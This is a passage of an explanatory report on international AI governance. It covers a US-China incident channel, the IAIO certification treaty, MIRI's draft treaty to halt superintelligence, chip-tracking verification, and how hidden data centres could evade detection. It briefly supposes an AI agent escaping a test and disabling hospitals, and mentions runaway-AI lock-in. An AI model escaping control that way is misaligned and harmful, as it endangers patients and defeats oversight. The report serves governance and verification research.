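Such a promise can become a norm, but as Bessent describes it, it is very loose. A human is "involved" if an officer approves each strike, and arguably also if an officer switches on a weapon in the morning and lets it choose targets all day. The two governments would have to choose between these meanings if they wrote down a definition.

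The incident channel could do more if both sides use it reliably. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI system inside a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that China would report nine in ten real accidents through the channel, but would report three in ten attacks as accidents. If a report arrives, the probability of an attack falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent (0.15 ÷ 0.60). If none arrives, it rises to about 88 per cent (0.35 ÷ 0.40). Once a channel exists, the lack of a report looks suspicious, so an official who fails to pass one on could make a crisis worse. Sending test logs with each report would make it harder to pass off an attack as an accident.

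### Does it help to have so many bodies?

These overlapping bodies form a regime complex with no central authority. Klein and Patrick saw three advantages in such a system for AI: different bodies can work on different problems at once, states can choose partners who suit the task, and cooperation can begin without a treaty.

Events in 2026 support all three to some extent. The UN panel published its findings while others argued about chips. Japan, Britain and seven other governments agreed on shutdown mechanisms in Paris without having to persuade the United States or China. The United States refuses to give the UN authority over AI but still talks to China about accidents, so if a single global body had handled everything, the United States might not have taken part at all.

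Klein and Patrick also expected gaps, because nobody is in charge of finding them. Military AI is the clearest gap. The UN panel, the Dialogue, the Russian draft and the Council of Europe's convention all exclude it. In November, UN members put off their discussion of AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru, which also reports that Russia sees no need for further limits on military AI. That leaves mainly the promise that Bessent described on television.

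The other danger is forum shopping, in which a state chooses whichever body is most likely to give it what it wants. Russia took its draft to a UN committee where developing countries have most of the votes. China's ambassador warned the Security Council against cliques two months after his government had founded its own organisation. India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and, about nine days later, voted with China and Russia for a UN text that the United States opposed. A government that belongs to several groups can put its effort into the one with the fewest obligations, though India may simply have wanted both secure supplies and a stronger UN.

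The number of bodies is only part of the problem. The United States and China also disagree about who should govern AI, and a single institution would not change that. Klein and Patrick proposed that countries negotiate shared principles at the start, but countries have not done so.

The fragmentation does more harm on some problems than on others. If nine governments agree on a format for test results, they benefit at once and others can adopt it later. But a limit on dangerous development has to include all the leading developers, and China's organisation, Pax Silica and the Paris Declaration each lack the United States, China or both.

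### Two empty columns

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* maps international initiatives and sorts them into seven "building blocks", such as red lines, safety standards and benefit sharing. It finds no initiative that covers emergency response or compliance mechanisms (ways to verify and enforce an agreement). The map describes the UN panel as forthcoming, so it predates most of the events of 2026.

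Through those events, states have made a start on emergency response. The US-China channel is meant for warnings, and the Paris signatories want rapid alert systems that build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. But if an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and disabled hospitals in Texas and Lyon while the channel still wasn't working, a Chinese official would have to ring an American counterpart. France, which is not part of that channel, could share what it knew with the other Paris signatories, but neither China nor the United States has promised to classify the incident in the same way.

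Nobody has a duty under these arrangements to help restore the hospitals' computers, so each country would rely on its own agencies and whatever help it could get. The UN panel might later explain what went wrong, if the developer chose to share its records.

Compliance has changed less. If the map's finding included the EU, it was already too broad, because the EU's AI Act provides for investigations and fines in 27 countries. The Council of Europe's convention also has a reporting system, though a weak one. The Paris Declaration supports independent evaluation but has no procedure for dealing with a signatory that refuses it. The Call for Control goes furthest. It suggests an institution that could verify what developers were doing and summon states when a model crossed a threshold, which would help to fill both gaps. Its supporters have so far only asked other countries to explore the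 idea.

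## Proposed treaties: certifying countries and halting superintelligence

The Call for Control does not explain how a new institution could check on developers or make governments comply. Researchers have designed two treaties that do. One would bar countries with weak safety rules from much of the trade in AI. The other would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, until developers know how to build it safely.

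### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. It would write minimum standards together with national regulators and companies, then audit each country to see whether it had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies themselves. In one version, each country would have to license:

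- the development and release of models that take more than about 10^24 operations to train;
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies.

A country without enough engineers could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, though its own government would still have to impose any penalties.

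Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, since the IAIO could not punish a country directly. For example, they would refuse a car if its maker designed the brakes with a model from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting AI chips to such countries. In the strongest version, a country must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

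That condition reverses the usual collective-action problem. A country that imposes a trade ban bears the cost, while other countries share the benefit, so each would rather leave the job to others. Under the IAIO, a member that doesn't enforce the ban loses its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets. Countries that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to join forces to change the rules, so enforcement is the default.

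Some evidence supports relying on trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

### Should Norland join?

Norland, an imaginary country, earns a profit of $3 billion a year from exporting goods that contain its own AI. Membership would cost it $1.4 billion a year, made up of $1.2 billion for regulators and safety work and the $0.2 billion it now saves by buying cheap AI from uncertified countries. If it stays out, it loses its sales to members, plus another $1 billion a year if members control the supply of advanced chips and refuse to sell it any.

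| Situation | Yearly cost of being outside | Yearly cost of membership | Norland's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members buy 30% of its AI exports and sell chips to anyone | $0.9 billion | $1.4 billion | Stay out |
| Members buy 30% and withhold chips | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | Join |
| Members buy 60% and withhold chips | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion | Join |
| A large member then leaves, so that members buy only 25% and no longer control chips | $0.75 billion | $1.4 billion | Leave |

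A treaty with few members will therefore attract few others, unless its members control something that everyone needs.

Suppose Norland joins when members buy 60 per cent of its exports. It could then save $0.2 billion a year by ignoring the import ban. If certification did not depend on enforcing the ban, Norland would probably ignore it, and so would the other members, until the ban had no effect. Because certification does depend on enforcement, Norland would risk losing $2.8 billion to save at most $1.4 billion, even if it also dropped its safety rules.

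Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left the treaty, others might follow, and the agreement could fall back to a weaker version or end altogether. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, are best placed to cause this. The treaty would put heavy pressure on a country like Norland but much less on these two.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car which AI model helped to design it. Certified and uncertified wood look the same too, so auditors certify every company that handles sustainable wood between the forest and the shop. AI would need a similar system, but software is far easier to copy than timber. Trager and colleagues accept that border controls would have to improve. Their proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services, because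 they think arms control would take longer to negotiate.

### Aviation, shipping, finance and nuclear power

The IAIO's designers borrow from three existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) deals with air travel, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) deals with shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works against money laundering. The designers contrast the IAIO with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

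| | Who sets the rules | Who inspects | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICAO** | ICAO | ICAO audits countries; some countries also run their own checks | National authorities, which can ban another country's airlines |
| **IMO** | IMO | IMO audits countries | Ports, which can detain ships or turn them away |
| **FATF** | FATF, through 40 recommendations | FATF evaluates each country's laws and how well officials apply them | FATF puts weak countries on a "grey" or "black" list |
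| **IAEA** | IAEA, under its agreements with states | IAEA inspectors | The UN Security Council, if it chooses to act |

In aviation, countries threatened with exclusion can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, other countries donated courses, and Kyrgyzstan fixed a significant safety concern. Worldwide, civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of the decline.

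The 1978 rule on tankers' ballast tanks, produced by a conference that the IMO convened, worked because port inspectors could see the tanks. AI has few comparable features that an inspector could check just by looking.

The FATF's record is harder to judge. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, which suggests that governments dislike being on its lists. But the amount of money criminals launder is hard to measure, so it is unclear how much the new laws reduced it. An AI organisation could have the same trouble if countries passed the right laws but their regulators seldom found dangerous models.

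The IAEA failed to detect secret nuclear sites in Iraq that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then began to consider intelligence from national governments, while keeping its own ability to check it. Staff signed non-disclosure agreements, and only a few of them could see the material. An AI inspectorate would need similar help, since a country that meant to cheat would not declare the data centre it was using to do so.

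The IAEA is also thought to have let some countries learn nuclear secrets, which is one reason Trager and colleagues want national regulators, rather than foreign inspectors, to examine leading companies. They compare their design with AI versions of the IAEA, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

| Model | Monitoring | Enforcement |
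|---|---|---|
| **IAIO** | Audits countries; could also track chips | Members restrict trade |
| **An IAEA for AI** | Inspects all AI activity centrally | Ambiguous: refers breaches to the Security Council, which may or may not act |
| **An IPCC for AI** | Gathers evidence about AI, but does not check compliance | None |
| **A CERN for AI** | None; does research, some of which could have military uses | None |

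Bodies modelled on the IPCC and CERN could work alongside an IAIO, for example by supplying the science behind its standards. The UN's scientific panel on AI already does some of what the IPCC does for climate change.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The IAIO would let countries keep building more powerful AI as long as they met its standards. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, think no regulator would know what standards to set, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty to stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on far smaller dangers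 such as nuclear accidents.

The limits on training and hardware are based on the number of operations in a training run and the number of chips in one place. The unit for chips is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
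| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Only in a monitored facility |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal under the ban. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could permit special training runs, for example in medicine.

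Sixteen H100 chips, the threshold for the hardware rule, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover a well-funded university laboratory but not a home computer. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and informers, then move them into facilities that inspectors could visit. They would also monitor chip factories and track every new chip.

**Research.** The treaty would restrict research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research that makes violations harder to detect, such as methods for spreading a training run across many sites. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted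 work.

**Inspections.** According to MIRI's *Summary*, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run. They could examine the code and data on site, and the technical body could pause the run. Any member could also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place it suspects.

A country asked about a possible breach would have five days to answer. If the treaty's Executive Council confirmed a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Against a credible attempt to build superintelligence, states could freeze assets, restrict trade, take the matter to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, attack the facility by cyber or military means. They would have to limit the harm to others, explain their actions publicly and stop once the project stopped.

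**Ending the halt.** The halt has no fixed end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that these methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a single project under worldwide monitoring is ready to proceed carefully. Leaders might also want solutions to mass unemployment and concentrated power first.

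Unlike the IAIO, the MIRI treaty allows for the possibility of an attack. Trade penalties would come too late if a single breach could be decisive, so the treaty lets states intervene before a project succeeds.

It does this far more convincingly against small countries than against the United States and China, which lead it. If the United States caught China training a forbidden model, it could hardly bomb the data centre without risking nuclear war. Its realistic options would be to impose sanctions or restart its own programme. The threat of restarting would deter China only if American officials could find the breach early enough to catch up.

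The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, countries have historically not demanded challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power. The publication proposes automatic inspections whenever monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services detects something unusual, so that no country would have to make an accusation. The MIRI treaty instead protects each side's right to use its own intelligence services. Neither side could veto the other's intelligence gathering, but the intelligence services might not be able to get inside a facility.

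### What the treaty's authors admit

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would sacrifice useful technology, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up America's lead. They also say that inspectors might leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers.

They also admit that the treaty might not work. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limits are cautious guesses. A different approach to AI might need far less hardware than today's. Because the treaty leaves existing chips intact, a country that abandoned it could quickly start a forbidden training run, whereas rebuilding a chip industry from nothing might take a decade or more. Leaders who suspected a secret project might decide that breaking the treaty themselves was the smaller risk.

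### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips.

They think the first two are technically possible. Inspectors in a monitored facility can use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still aren't sure what the chips are doing, they can turn off the power. New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing chips.

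Undeclared chips are much harder to track. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

How easily anyone could spot such a site depends on its size:

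| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Electricity records help with the larger sites, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. These figures apply when nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment could hide a site with 10,000 chips and possibly one with 100,000, though intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

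Enforcing the MIRI treaty would require finding sites much smaller than those satellites can identify. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 1,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^22 per day and exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 in 29 days. A site that looks like a supermarket from above could therefore complete an illegal training run in a month. To detect it, someone would have to notice from sales records that chips were missing or hear about the site from an employee.

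### What is ready

Governments can already send inspectors, install cameras, buy satellite images and switch off machines. Methods for checking a facility while it keeps working and its secrets stay protected are less advanced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, but that most of the methods it examines need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, including functions built into chips, network taps, sensors and information from staff, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

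*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, special hardware in each data centre would record what the chips sent and received. A separate centre that both sides trusted would rerun a sample of the work, and a mismatch would suggest that the chips had been doing something else. The report is much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where detailed checks face severe political obstacles.

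Such equipment now exists in pilot form. In August 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described two projects. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia chips and reruns samples of their work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting the technology it builds, and a system that works on one rack may not work in a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner wants to cheat.

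Employees of the leading developers have asked for more of this work. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter argues that companies and countries may need more time, but that competition keeps each of them from slowing down on its own. It does not ask for a pause or for either treaty.

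The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies welcomed the letter, which appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found disagreement in the comments that signatories added. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

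The tools may take longer to build than the signatories want. In November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even MacAskill's one-month pause depends on countries being able to show that they have stopped.

### When training needs fewer chips

Both treaties use computing power as a proxy for danger, and better algorithms make that proxy less reliable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would need:

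| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed to train it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 12 |

After a little over four years, training the same model would take fewer than 10^22 operations, so the treaty would not require anyone to approve or monitor it. Sixteen chips outside any monitored facility could train the model in under three weeks. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, but it would then have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring people's own computers might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

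That is why they would restrict research. If the restrictions made each threefold improvement take four years instead of one, the limits would last almost 17 years. But progress can also be sudden. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh. A secret discovery of that size would use up nearly two years of safety margin at the normal pace, and inspectors might have no warning.

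The problem became more urgent on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations and said that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the figures really bad news for treaties that depend on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

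The severity of this problem depends on the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A ban at 10^27 would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026, although the two proposals with that limit would require a licence from 10^25. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would catch far smaller models, but it is much closer to the point where hidden sites are impossible to find. The IAIO's suggested licensing threshold is also 10^24, and its designers expected to adjust it as algorithms improved.

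Another option is to measure the model instead of the computation. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms in that stage. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss misses the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so the measure would not help them find a secret model.

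### Rivalry

Many American officials and researchers fear that slowing down would let China win. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that the anxiety is partly psychological. If every sign of Chinese progress is taken as evidence that the lead is too small, the lead will never seem large enough to slow down.

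A treaty avoids part of this problem because both countries would stop. MIRI's researchers agree that the United States should not halt alone, since they estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect leaders to cooperate once those leaders understand that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The race would then be closer to an assurance game, in which each country prefers to stop if the other does too. But a leader who thinks the danger is small, or that his country could control such a system, would still see the treaty as giving up a winning position.

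### Power

A halt could also create the kind of concentrated power that people fear from AI. The MIRI treaty would give two governments joint control over which large models anyone may train, and let them monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards.

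This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but much less so if it is not, because the new powers would exist from the first day. The treaty also has no automatic end, so while it would prevent lock-in by a runaway AI, it risks locking in its own leaders' control. Members would review it every three years, but fundamental changes need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could keep the halt in place after most of the world wanted to lift it. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but the others can use that time to make sure it has no means of building superintelligence.

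The IAIO would spread power more widely because national regulators would keep most of it. Its designers suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and others for countries without frontier developers.

### Benefits

Either treaty could deprive people of useful technology, and poorer countries have reason to object if rich ones stop development after benefiting from it first. The MIRI treaty reduces the loss by allowing existing models and narrow uses, but it would still delay general models that might find new medicines.

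*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise based on four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, and only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk AI. Countries would ban AI that posed an extreme risk until it could be made safe. Separate agreements would help poorer countries get access to AI and a share of the income from it. The paper recommends promising to share this income before anyone has earned it, when companies and governments have less to give up.

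This would preserve more of the benefits than a halt, and it would give countries without AI companies a reason to sign. But someone would have to decide a model's level before it is built. If developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do, the joint laboratory could build one that should have been banned.

### Getting governments to agree

These proposals will not happen unless governments want them, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. They hope a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could change that, and they want a plan ready if that happens.

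MIRI therefore proposes smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate limits on training that each side could verify, and jointly test ways of checking compliance.

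The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles one of these steps. Telling each other about training runs would require much more trust, because each country would reveal when its companies expected to pull ahead. Work on verification can start without that trust. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, many verification tools would also help a government enforce its domestic rules, so they would be worth building even if the two countries never signed a treaty.
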